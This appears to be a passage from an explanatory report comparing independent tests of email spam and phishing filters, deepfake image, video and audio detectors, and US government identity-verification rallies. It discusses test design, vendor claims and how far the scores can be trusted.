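These results separate strong filters from weak ones. In June, the open-source version of Rspamd missed 4,973 phishing emails, while Bitdefender missed seven. Eight products earned VBSpam+, Zoho earned the basic award, and neither version of Rspamd earned an award.

The ranking of the top filters means very little. NoSpamProxy came first in June with 12 missed messages out of nearly 98,000, while SEPPmail missed 17.2 and Bitdefender 17.6. The totals include fractions because a missed message that some people might want counts as a fifth of a miss. In March, Bitdefender came first and NoSpamProxy third. Spam also arrives in bursts of nearly identical messages, and one campaign that Răileanu and Luca noticed in February lasted only about five minutes. A filter that misses one burst can drop several places, so confidence limits that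 treat each message as independent understate the uncertainty.

A high score can also hide poor performance on difficult messages. Suppose 99% of the spam in a test is so crude that every filter catches it. A filter that misses half of the rest still scores 99.5%, and adding more crude spam would raise its score further.

Small differences are more convincing when they recur. Zoho missed 44 phishing emails in March and 53 in June, compared with three and seven for Bitdefender. That is reasonable evidence that Bitdefender catches more of this kind of phishing, even though their percentage scores look similar. SEPPmail, however, missed more phishing emails than Bitdefender in March and fewer in June.

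Coro's results were much less stable. It missed a quarter of the phishing in March and won no award, then caught nearly all of it in June and earned VBSpam+. Răileanu and Luca report that it received the basic award in September. The product may have changed, but the mix of mail also affects results. More than half of Coro's misses in March came from one feed, MXMailData, which supplied only 9% of the spam.

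Outside official test periods, Virus Bulletin sends each vendor weekly feedback, including copies of up to 400 emails per category that its product got wrong. This helps vendors fix real faults, but it may also make their filters better at catching mail from Virus Bulletin's sources than mail in general, and the next official round uses many of the same feeds.

### The half that stays private

Half of the products in Virus Bulletin's March, June and September 2026 tests took part privately, so Virus Bulletin did not publish their names or scores. Eleven products took part publicly in June, which implies about eleven private ones. Nine of the public products, or 82%, won an award. The share for all 22 could be anywhere from 41%, if no private product met the award standard, to 91%, if all of them did. It is probably below 82%, because vendors with good filters have more reason to publish their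 scores.

The public June results also leave out Microsoft, Proofpoint, Check Point and Mimecast, which are among the companies that argue most about who is best. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them took part privately. Virus Bulletin's rules let it test a product publicly even if the vendor doesn't volunteer, so it could fill some of these gaps.

The ban on withdrawal ensured that Coro's poor result in March appeared in full. But the published rules don't stop a vendor from testing privately until its scores are good and then joining the public test. Private participants may also use a version of the product that customers can't buy.

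### What add-ons catch after Microsoft 365

Virus Bulletin began a second test in May 2026, for products that customers add to Microsoft 365. Virus Bulletin used the same live mail sources as for VBSpam, but the accounts had only Exchange Online Protection, Microsoft's basic filter, and not Defender for Office 365. It scored each add-on solely on the messages that Microsoft had let through:

$$\text{incremental detection rate} = \frac{\text{malicious messages the add-on caught}}{\text{malicious messages Microsoft let through}}$$

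Microsoft's filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages, six of 234 messages carrying malware and none of 3,704 phishing messages. Of the two add-ons in the test, Elpha Secure caught 107 of the 108 spam messages that Microsoft's filter missed, and Coro caught 99. Both caught all six messages with malware, and no phishing messages remained for them to catch.

Virus Bulletin's figure for Elpha Secure's 107 catches is 99.1%. Microsoft's own benchmark method would instead divide those catches by the 25,502 spam messages that Microsoft stopped, giving an uplift of 0.42%.

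The headline figure of zero phishing messages delivered to the inbox depends partly on a counting rule. Virus Bulletin ran each add-on in its own Microsoft 365 account and counted a message as stopped in both accounts if Microsoft quarantined it in either. The detailed results for Elpha Secure's account list seven phishing messages as delivered to the inbox. The headline figure most likely leaves them out because Microsoft quarantined them in Coro's account. Virus Bulletin calls the combined baseline a "synthetic construct" that may not match what any single customer would experience. Counting all seven as misses would still give a miss rate of only 0.2% (7 of 3,704).

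Microsoft's filter also sent five of the 376 legitimate emails to the junk folder, a false alarm rate of 1.3%. In VBSpam, a product with that rate would lose 6.6 points and could not earn either award. Virus Bulletin warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft 365 from either figure, since they reflect one configuration and one mix of mail.

The next round, in August, was larger. Virus Bulletin reports that Microsoft let through four of 9,725 phishing messages. The two add-ons switched rank, with Coro catching 96% of the remaining spam and Elpha Secure 94%. Coro also won a badge for catching all four of the remaining phishing messages, and Elpha Secure did not.

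### Tests of phishing websites

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests whether security software and web browsers block phishing pages. It does not test whether they block the message that led the user there. According to its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, the laboratory collects links from spam and the web and opens each one at the same time on identical computers, one for each product. A product succeeds only if it warns the user before they enter any information. The laboratory resets every computer before opening the next link, and it must work quickly because phishing sites may disappear within hours.

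AV-Comparatives uses this method for two tests, one of which is a certification. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2025* (2025) sets the pass mark at 85% of phishing sites blocked and also checks that products don't block legitimate sites, especially online banks. The May 2026 round used 275 phishing links, so a product could miss 41 and still pass. TechRadar's *NordVPN’s next-gen antivirus aces independent testing with a 96% phishing block rate* (2026) reports that NordVPN's software blocked 96% of the phishing links and none of the 200 legitimate banking links.

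The other test compares products every few months, and its scores vary much more than VBSpam's. Tom's Guide's *NordVPN's Next-Gen Antivirus scores 94% in independent phishing and malware testing* (2026) reports results from the August 2026 test, which used 250 phishing links and 250 legitimate ones. Avast and Norton each blocked 96% of the phishing links, NordVPN 94%, K7 70% and Dr. Web 57%. The two leaders blocked five more links than NordVPN and nearly 100 more than Dr. Web.

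Scores can also change a lot within a year. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), Google Chrome's built-in protection blocked 70% of phishing pages in the first round, then 63%, 50% and 41% in the next three. Opera rose from 45% to 74% over the same four rounds, while Avast and Norton stayed at 94% or 95%. A buyer who saw only the first round would have ranked Chrome well above Opera, but by the third round that order no longer held.

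None of these figures measures the protection a person with several defences would get. AV-Comparatives turns off Chrome's own protection when it tests security software in Chrome, so that the software gets no credit for what the browser blocks. In November 2025, Chrome alone blocked 41% of the links and Dr. Web alone blocked 38%. Together they would have blocked between 41% (if Chrome blocked every link that Dr. Web did) and 79% (if they blocked none of the same links). A mail filter might also have stopped many of the messages containing these links, which is one reason the scores of email products and website blockers aren't comparable.

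### Attacks built in the laboratory

Mail from spam traps contains few of the attacks that businesses fear most. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, colleague or supplier and asks for a payment or confidential information. The message may contain no link or attachment for a filter to inspect, and a criminal who has researched a company has no reason to send it to a spam trap.

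SE Labs, the British laboratory that reviewed Microsoft's benchmark, writes such attacks itself. Its *Advanced Security* (2025), on its method for testing email products, describes a replica of a small business with named employees, clients and suppliers. Each organisation has its own domain, typically more than a year old, because a new domain would be an easy warning sign. Staff base their attacks on intelligence about real ones and write several versions of each scenario, such as an urgent request for payment. They first check on an unprotected computer that malicious links and files work. In May 2025 SE Labs removed ordinary mass-produced threats from this test, so it now covers almost exactly what VBSpam leaves out.

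The laboratory checks each mailbox when the attack arrives and again 24 hours later, to see whether the product has removed anything it first let through. It then awards points for where the message ended up:

| What the product did | Points if the message is a threat | Points if it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Left it in the inbox | −10 | +10 |
| An add-on moved it to junk, still dangerous | −7 | +7 |
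| An email platform with no add-on moved it to junk | +5 | −5 |
| Quarantined it where the user can release it | +6 | −6 |
| Quarantined it where only an administrator can | +10 | −10 |
| Blocked it | +10 | −10 |

VBSpam gives a filter full credit for correctly marking a message as spam. SE Labs deducts seven points from an add-on that only moves a working attack to the junk folder, nearly as many as it would for doing nothing, because the user can still open the message. The same product could therefore do very well in one test and badly in the other. SE Labs says these weights reflect its own opinion and invites readers to apply different ones to the raw data.

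SE Labs also tries to match its legitimate messages to the attacks. If some attacks contain Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), so do some of the legitimate messages. Matched messages are a better control than discussion-list mail, but SE Labs still chooses ones that ordinary users wouldn't easily mistake for malicious. Real invoices and payment requests are often harder to judge.

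SE Labs' reports don't always include competing products. Its *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026) covers only Cisco's Secure Email Threat Defense, so it can't show whether a competitor would have done better on the same attacks. When SE Labs tested Microsoft Defender for Office 365 in 2024, it used Microsoft's recommended configuration instead of the default, and Microsoft still suggested changes afterwards. A customer who keeps the default settings may get a different result.

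Another laboratory, Artifact Security, included more of the large vendors in its evaluation for the first half of 2026. AMTSO's *Artifact Security Email Phishing and BEC Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), an entry in the public register of a testing-standards body, lists Barracuda, Check Point, Darktrace, Google and Microsoft. The evaluation's main aim was to measure protection against phishing and business email compromise. It also aimed to measure clean-up after delivery, including whether a product can contain the threat, detect an account takeover and reverse harmful changes to the account's settings. An intruder might, for example, add a rule that forwards all mail about invoices to an outside address. Removing the original phishing email would leave that rule in place, so a test that checked only the inbox would count the attack as resolved even though the intruder was still receiving the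 mail.

### Who chooses the attacks

A filter's score can change greatly with the source of the attacks. Varonis commissioned the testing company Tolly to compare its email filter with three rivals on 253 malicious emails. Varonis caught 99%, Abnormal Security 76%, Mimecast 61% and Microsoft Defender for Office 365 23%. Yet in Virus Bulletin's add-on test, Microsoft's more basic filter stopped all or nearly all of the phishing.

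Both results could be accurate for the emails used. Tolly took its emails from recent submissions to OpenPhish, a public source of phishing links, and from Varonis's own database of phishing threats. A vendor's database contains many attacks that the vendor already recognises, which gives the vendor an advantage, even if unintended. Virus Bulletin's phishing emails came from mass mailings, which a company with as many mailboxes as Microsoft has probably seen many times. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of attacks that Microsoft's filters would stop at a particular company.

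Academic researchers can study the effect of one feature of a test by changing it and keeping the rest the same. *PhreshPhish* did this with prevalence, the share of items that a filter should flag. Prevalence also matters in VBSpam, where almost 99% of the messages in June were spam. Rspamd Premium flagged two of the 1,177 legitimate emails, a false alarm rate of 0.17%, and more than 99.99% of its flags in the test were correct. If only 1% of incoming mail were spam, the same false alarm and miss rates would mean that about 85% of its flags were correct.

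Phishing written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, needs the same kind of controlled comparison. VBSpam and SE Labs classify messages by purpose, not authorship, so their scores can't show whether filters miss more of the messages written by models. A tester could write the same scam twice, once by hand and once with a model, and send both versions from the same address with the same link. Results may differ between products. A research detector that reads only the text has no other evidence to use if a model removes the clumsy wording, whereas a commercial filter can also check the sender's history and where the link leads. The commercial filter loses much of that advantage if the message comes from a hijacked account and contains no link.

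## How do deepfake detectors perform when outsiders test them?

Academic researchers do much of the outside testing of deepfake detectors, since they can download free detectors and make their own fakes. They mostly find that detectors with excellent scores on older benchmarks do much worse on fakes from social media or from recent AI models. Commercial detectors usually beat free ones, but fewer studies include them, and the commercial detectors' results range from nearly perfect to very poor.

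### Fakes from the internet

Researchers long tested detectors on collections made in a laboratory. One of the best known is FaceForensics++ (2019), which was made by running a few face-altering programs on real videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) made the gap between scores on such collections and performance in real use widely known. It contains deepfakes that people posted on social media or submitted to a detection platform in 2024, along with genuine material: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that started near the maximum of 1 and lost half of its score did no better than chance.

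In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, commercial detectors and open-source detectors further trained on the new material did better than open-source detectors without that training, but neither group was as accurate as human forensic analysts. The test items were probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because people tend to submit items to a detection platform when they already doubt them.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, ran a similar test on political fakes, using 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a mostly American collection of items shared on social media from 2018 onwards. News organisations or fact-checkers had examined each item before the researchers labelled it. People had wrongly called some of the genuine items deepfakes, so these are a harder test for false alarms than ordinary photographs.

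The best detector from a university or government body reached an AUC of 0.748 on images and 0.737 on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but Lin and colleagues found that all of them struggled with real political deepfakes. Simple changes to a file also reduced performance, especially on video, but hardly affected most of the vision-language models tested (general-purpose chatbots that can also read images).

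Lin and colleagues suggest that paid tools may benefit from frequent updates, more varied training data and, for some vision-language models, the ability to look things up. Some of these advantages may apply only to well-known fakes. Most of the fakes in the collection date from 2023 and 2024, and fact-checkers had published verdicts on them, so a tool could have been trained on some of them or found the verdicts online. Neither would help it detect a new fake made to defraud one person.

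### Fakes from recent generators

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 free detection methods, in 23 versions, as their developers had released them. They used 12 collections containing 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75.0% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. On pictures from three recent generators (Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7), average accuracy was only 18% to 30%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the detectors must have classed most of these pictures as genuine.

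No method was best on every collection. Ren and colleagues compared the rankings from different collections using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.87 down to 0.01, so for some pairs of collections, a buyer who knew how every detector ranked on one would know almost nothing about how they ranked on the other. The researchers used the detectors' default thresholds, so some methods may be better than their accuracy suggests.

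Fakes from the internet seldom come with a record of which generator made them. When a detector fails on one, researchers can't easily tell whether the generator, the compression or the scene was responsible. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a video benchmark that keeps most of these things constant. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking, cut each to five seconds, removed the sound, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 model describe the scene. Seven recent video generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, then made 2,420 matching fakes. All seven worked from the descriptions, and the three open-source generators also made versions that started from a real clip's first frame.

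All nine detectors tested were trained on FaceForensics++. The best, GenD-PE, reached an AUC of 0.697 on *DF26*, down from 0.899 on CelebDF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces. DFD-FCG fell from 0.943 to 0.498. Two people helped build both *DF26* and GenD-PE, but this is a small concern because even GenD-PE did badly.

Results varied even more between individual generators. PwTF-DVD, which detects irregularities between frames, had an AUC of 0.929 on clips that Wan 2.2 generated from text, but 0.267 on clips from Veo 3.1. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rates the real clip in a pair as more likely to be fake. Another detector, Effort, did this in 86% of comparisons between a real clip and one from Grok Imagine. It had learned to detect traces of face manipulation, and a fully generated clip may contain fewer of those than a compressed video of a real person.

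Shykula and colleagues also showed the clips to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognised 52.6% of the fakes. The volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, although the researchers describe their performance on the fakes as near chance. Their answers convert roughly to an AUC of 0.64, about the same as the second-best detector's. The volunteers and the detectors struggled with different fakes. When the generator LTX 2.3 started from a real frame, the volunteers spotted only 25% of its clips, hardly more than the share of real clips they called fake. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same clips.

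### Commercial services on difficult pictures

Neither of these two studies tested a commercial detector. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five in VendorBench-100, alongside seven vision-language models and 24 free detectors. They chose the 100 pictures to be difficult. The fakes include face swaps on otherwise genuine selfies, stills from generated videos, and real photographs in which a phone's AI editor had changed one small area. They consider these edits the hardest fakes to detect because nearly all of the picture is authentic.

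| Service | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | AUC | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 0.979 | 0.2 seconds |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.890 | 21.9 seconds |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.923 | 5.3 seconds |
| Hive AI | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.900 | 1.7 seconds |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.702 | 1.1 seconds |

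Neural Defend gave no verdict on one of the fakes. The median MCC was 0.32 for the commercial services, 0.20 for the vision-language models and 0.06 for the free detectors, so the commercial services did best on average. But three free detectors had a higher MCC than Sightengine, a commercial service, and DRCT, a free detector from academic research, had a higher AUC (0.866) than any vision-language model. With only 100 pictures, many of these rankings could change if the test were repeated.

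Some of the differences between services may come from how the researchers converted each service's output into a yes or no. Neural Defend runs several checks on a picture, and Deshmukh and colleagues used the highest of the resulting scores, which makes a flag more likely and so helps the service in a test where most pictures are fake. TruthScan returns both a score and a verdict, and they applied a threshold of 0.5 to the score, so a customer who follows the verdict might get different results. In *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models*, a test of two public tools on 20 viral videos, the detection rate also depended heavily on whether the label "Suspicious" counted as a detection.

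The pictures were also small. In 78 of the 100, the longer side was at most 256 pixels, far less than in a photograph straight from a phone. A bank that asks new customers for a full-size selfie gives its detector many more pixels to analyze.

### Why detectors fail on new fakes

Different ways of making a fake leave different traces. A face-swapping program puts a new face into a real frame and may leave a faint seam around it. A model that generates the whole picture leaves no seam, but it can produce regular patterns in the fine detail. A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training set from the genuine items there, and nothing in that set trains it to recognize other kinds of fake.

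Shykula and colleagues measured how much old training data contributed to the failures. They retrained GenD-PE, each time on one open-source generator's clips of official statements, then tested it on interviews and people talking to a camera. The table gives the AUC for the four commercial generators and the average over all seven, including both ways of using the open-source ones.

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average |
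|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

After training on HunyuanVideo clips, GenD-PE was very good at detecting fakes from three commercial generators it had not been trained on. Much of its earlier failure was therefore due to old training data. But it got no better at detecting clips from Kling, and training on LTX clips made it worse on average. Training on Wan 2.2 clips did not help it detect clips from Wan 2.6, although Alibaba makes both generators. A developer who adds fakes from one new generator to the training data can't assume that the detector will detect fakes from another.

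Ren and colleagues found the same for images. Versions of a detector with identical designs differed in performance by 20% to 60% depending on their training data. Better data also seem to matter more than larger models for detecting fake voices over the phone. But developers can't always use the data they want. Shykula and colleagues got their commercial clips through a platform whose terms let researchers use the clips to test detectors but not to train them.

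Compression also makes detectors fail. Social media platforms shrink uploads and compress them again, which discards fine detail that people hardly miss but many detectors rely on. About 87% of Lin and colleagues' images were at 720p or 480p, which they consider relatively low quality. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. They also found that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could reduce performance significantly. Their code is in an online account of Sumsub, which sells identity checks and benefits if buyers distrust free detectors.

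Compression alters genuine pictures as well. Lin and colleagues compared how fine and coarse detail is distributed in pictures from different sources, and found that genuine pictures from social media differed substantially from those in laboratory collections. One of those collections takes its genuine faces from large, high-quality files, and another from celebrity portraits published in 2015. A detector trained on such pictures may have had no examples of genuine photographs as they usually appear online, so it could raise false alarms as well as miss fakes.

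Benchmarks can also contain accidental clues about which items are fake. Suppose all the genuine pictures in a collection are JPEG files from the web, and all the fakes come straight from a generator. A detector could then get a nearly perfect score by recognising JPEG compression, and would label as genuine any fake that someone had saved as a JPEG. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier research in which compression explained part of detectors' apparently high accuracy. The retrained GenD-PE may also have benefited from such clues. Its real clips came from existing public video collections, and converting every clip to the same format doesn't erase all signs of earlier compression.

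Researchers can check how much skill a benchmark demands by using a linear probe, a very simple classifier on top of a general-purpose model. They start with a model that learned from ordinary images, videos or speech and never received any training in spotting fakes. The model turns each item *x* into a list of numbers, its features *f(x)*. The researchers leave the model unchanged and fit only a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

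$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

The probe's output, *s(x)*, serves as the detection score. On video, image and audio benchmarks, such probes perform nearly as well as purpose-built detectors. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific about forgery, and an elaborate new design that scores slightly higher may be no better at detecting fakes in circulation.

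The probes don't prove that the detectors rely on accidental clues, because general-purpose features may contain real evidence of synthesis. GenD-PE itself builds on a general-purpose model. To distinguish real evidence from accidental clues, a tester would need fakes from a generator absent from the training data and genuine items from a new source, all compressed the same way.

### The Podonos audio benchmark

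Results for audio look much better. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* compared four commercial voice detectors and four free ones in May 2026, and two of the commercial detectors were more than 96% accurate.

| System | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.05% | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Aurigin AI | 96.75% | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Hive AI | 83.53% | 69.5% | 2.4% |
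| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 96.4% | 53.7% |
| Wav2Vec2 (free) | 62.89% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| RawNet2 (free) | 50.66% | 37.3% | 35.9% |
| LCNN (free) | 50.00% | 100% | 100% |
| AASIST (free) | 48.17% | 48.9% | 52.6% |

Reality Defender's figures exclude the 17.2% of clips it rejected because it does not evaluate audio shorter than 1.5 seconds. It ranked second among 36 detectors on images in VendorBench-100 but flagged more than half of the genuine voices in this audio test as fake, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a company's image results will carry over to audio.

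Podonos, a startup that sells evaluations of voice AI, chose the clips and scored the results. It doesn't compete with any of the companies in the table, but the winner, Resemble AI, has been its customer. Resemble used Podonos' evaluation service before releasing its speech generator, Chatterbox, and Podonos' *Benchmarking Chatterbox Turbo* describes a further evaluation for Resemble. This is not evidence that Podonos favoured Resemble or that Resemble paid for the detector benchmark. But a testing company has an incentive to keep its customers happy, so buyers should know about the relationship.

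Podonos' public project page, *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, lists Resemble's own generator, Chatterbox, among the roughly 25 that made the fakes. Resemble presumably knows Chatterbox's output well, and the later version, Chatterbox Turbo, adds a watermark by default that identifies its recordings. If each generator made an equal share of the 2,262 fakes, about 90 came from Chatterbox. If Resemble's detector had missed all of them, its accuracy would have been about 96%, slightly below Aurigin's. Any advantage on Chatterbox's fakes could therefore have decided first place, but it can't explain why both companies scored so highly.

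Podonos publishes the audio for the second round of its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* but keeps the correct answers secret. Half of the 4,524 clips are genuine recordings, all taken from three public collections of people reading aloud, so anyone could identify many of them by matching them to the originals, without using a detector. Vendors can also run their own detectors and email in the answers. There is no sign that any vendor cheated, but a result submitted this way doesn't come from a third-party test, because the vendor ran the product.

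Both leading companies advertised their results. In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, Resemble's chief executive, Ahmed (2026), announced "We ranked first", gave both companies' error rates correctly and noted that the test covers only English. Ahmed also wrote that the secret answers kept vendors from tuning their products to the test, but did not mention that the audio is public.

Aurigin came second, but Sennhauser's post *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency* says the benchmark "confirms" that Aurigin's detector "leads the field in terms of accuracy". The post gives Aurigin's score but not Resemble's higher one. It also says Aurigin's detector is about 100 times cheaper to run than the other leading detector, which is Aurigin's own estimate. Podonos measured speed, and the two companies' results were close. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI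 shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reported both companies' scores and repeated the cost claim, attributing it to Aurigin.

### Whether the audio test was easier

The four free detectors in the Podonos benchmark did little better than guessing, or worse, which is consistent with the academic studies. The best commercial products scored high, but their scores don't contradict those studies, because the task was probably easier than detecting fakes on real calls.

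One reason is the genuine speech used in the tests. According to *AUDDT*, a toolkit for testing detectors on many audio collections, existing collections consist mainly of scripted, studio-quality speech, which sounds quite different from someone calling a bank from a busy street. In AUDDT's tests, a widely used free detector did well on conventional fakes but much worse on speech from everyday settings, speech in unfamiliar languages and higher-quality fakes. It also often classed genuine recordings as fake after harmless processing, such as compression or software that makes speech clearer. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, therefore recommend testing detectors on several different kinds of genuine speech.

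Resemble's scores on another leaderboard, DFBench, suggest that the choice of genuine speech affects test results for commercial products too. Resemble detected 98.9% of the fakes there, almost the same as in the Podonos test, but its false alarm rate was 5.6%, more than twice as high.

The fakes may also have been fairly easy to detect, because they came from well-known speech generators that vendors can use to make training data. Training on them is sensible, since criminals use the same generators. But a test on such fakes doesn't measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar generators, which is where the image and video detectors failed.

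The Podonos results support the claim that good commercial detectors can recognise clear English speech from popular generators, but not Aurigin's conclusion that its detector is ready to check every phone call automatically. If one call in 1,000 were fake, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms for each fake it caught, even if it did as well on phone calls as it did on people reading aloud.

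Scores on the benchmark have since risen further. Podonos has now tested 28 systems, and 13 of them are at least 95% accurate. The new leader, Neural Defend, scored 99.93%, or about three mistakes in 4,524 clips. The detectors may have improved, or vendors may have fitted them to the benchmark's recordings, which anyone can download. Podonos could find out by testing the same products on new, private clips.

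### Do researchers test outdated versions?

Vendors often object that poor results in academic studies come from free or outdated detectors. Ahmed writes that Resemble updates its detector every week or two, and that a product last updated six months ago doesn't protect customers from current threats. Sennhauser points out that the free voice detectors in the Podonos test were trained on a 2019 dataset that predates today's voice-cloning tools.

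The objection is fair for several of the studies. All nine detectors in *DF26* were trained on a dataset published in 2019, and Ren and colleagues tested only free detectors. These results show how such a detector performs when a buyer downloads it and uses it unchanged, but not how a commercial product would have done on the same fakes. Retraining GenD-PE on new data, with no other change, raised its AUC on Veo 3.1 clips from 0.766 to 0.956, which supports the vendors.

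It doesn't explain the poor results of commercial products. Those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were less accurate than human analysts, and the paid tools that Lin and colleagues tested still had trouble with political fakes. In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues sent their pictures to five live commercial services, and three missed most of the fakes at the researchers' threshold. In the first Podonos round, one commercial detector missed 30% of the fakes and another flagged more than half of the genuine clips.

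Recent training data doesn't guarantee a good detector either. The second round of the Podonos benchmark included two free detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, a newer collection of fake speech, and their accuracy was 57% and 48%. A free detector has since passed 95%, according to Podonos.

If products really change every week or two, their good results go out of date as quickly as their bad ones. Resemble's 98.05% applies to the version Podonos tested in May 2026, and a customer who buys today would get a different one.

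## What have government tests of identity checks and deepfake detectors found?

The US Department of Homeland Security tests the software that banks and public agencies use to check people's identity online. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally, first held in 2025, compares commercial products on the same tasks, and the department sets the pass marks beforehand. Most products matched selfies to identity cards well enough to pass. But only one of seven products could reliably tell genuine cards from counterfeits, and only two of 18 met every requirement for spotting masks, photographs and screens held up to the camera.

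### How the rally works

Someone who opens a bank account from home usually photographs an identity card and then takes a selfie. One program checks whether the card is genuine, and another compares the selfie with the photo on the card. A third, the liveness detector, checks whether a live person was in front of the camera. The rally has a separate track for each type of program, and a vendor can enter one without the others.

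Researchers from the contractor SAIC carry out the tests at the Maryland Test Facility. For the selfie track they used 1,632 volunteers and three ordinary smartphones (an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22), according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. For each measure the department sets a "threshold", the least it considers acceptable, and a stricter "goal". Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by one of the vendors, lists those for selfie matching:

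| Error | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't extract a face from the selfie or the card | 5% | 1% |
| The system rejects the card's real owner (false non-match rate) | 5% | 1% |
| The system accepts an impostor (false match rate) | 0.05% | 0.01% |

For the first two errors, the department judges a product by its worst combination of phone and issuing state. Paravision did worst on Maryland licences photographed with the Pixel, failing to extract one face in 298. The rule is demanding but sensible, because an average over three phones could hide the fact that a product barely works on one of them.

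The department publishes the results under codes such as "PAD-P 9" and leaves it to vendors to reveal which product is theirs.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a face check by showing the camera a mask, photograph or screen. An injection attack feeds the software false video in place of the camera's signal. A criminal can use a deepfake in either attack, by playing it on a tablet in front of a phone or by using software that passes it off as video from the phone's camera.

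ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. As *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains, testers report two error rates, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{attacks presented}} \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine users rejected as attacks}}{\text{genuine attempts}}$$

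The BPCER is therefore the false alarm rate under another name, and the APCER is 100% minus the detection rate.

The APCER, like a phishing filter's score, depends on which attacks the tester chooses. In a list of biometric standards, Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes "required attacks in tests" only as a possible future part of the standard. The rally sorts its own attacks into three classes, which Paravision (2026) describes as printouts and screen replays (class A), masks and cut-out photographs (class B), and attacks that need specialised hardware or cost more (class C).

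None of these classes covers injection, so a liveness detector that stopped every mask in the rally could still accept a deepfake fed straight into the app. Laboratories use a different standard for injection, CEN TS 18099, according to iProov (2025), a vendor of face checks that has passed a test under that standard.

### Selfies and documents

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 selfie matchers met all the thresholds, and five of those also met all the goals. Three of the weakest products rejected more than half of the cards' real owners, and some had trouble even finding and cropping the portrait on the card.

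The main false match rate comes from pairing people at random, which makes impostors easier to detect than in most real frauds. A criminal with a choice of stolen licences will pick one whose owner looks similar. The department therefore also paired volunteers of similar age, sex and race, and the median system accepted these impostors 11 times as often. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these errors to an acceptable level.

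Products did much worse on the document track. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a test on smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit cards. The department's forensic laboratory helped supply the counterfeits. A product could fail by accepting counterfeits, rejecting genuine cards or being unable to process an image, and the threshold for each error was 10%. Of the seven products, five accepted too many counterfeits and four rejected too many genuine cards, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97% of genuine cards while accepting more than 10% of counterfeits, so it was over three times as likely to accept a counterfeit card as a genuine one.

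Microblink's product was the only one that passed on every measure. It accepted 0.88% of counterfeits, rejected 3.15% of genuine cards and processed every image. Sources differ on which cards were used in the test. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink (2026) describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC. The discrepancy matters to a buyer with customers across the country, because an earlier test by the department found that performance depends on which state issued the card.

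That earlier test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, had 12 document checkers examine 1,000 real cards and 1,000 fakes. The department withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, but Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that Arun Vemury, who works on the programme, told a reporter they "were quite large". The rally's figures are therefore an improvement for buyers. As long as the products' names stay hidden, the figures are of little use to criminals, but they are also of little use to customers of the products that failed.

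### Liveness detectors

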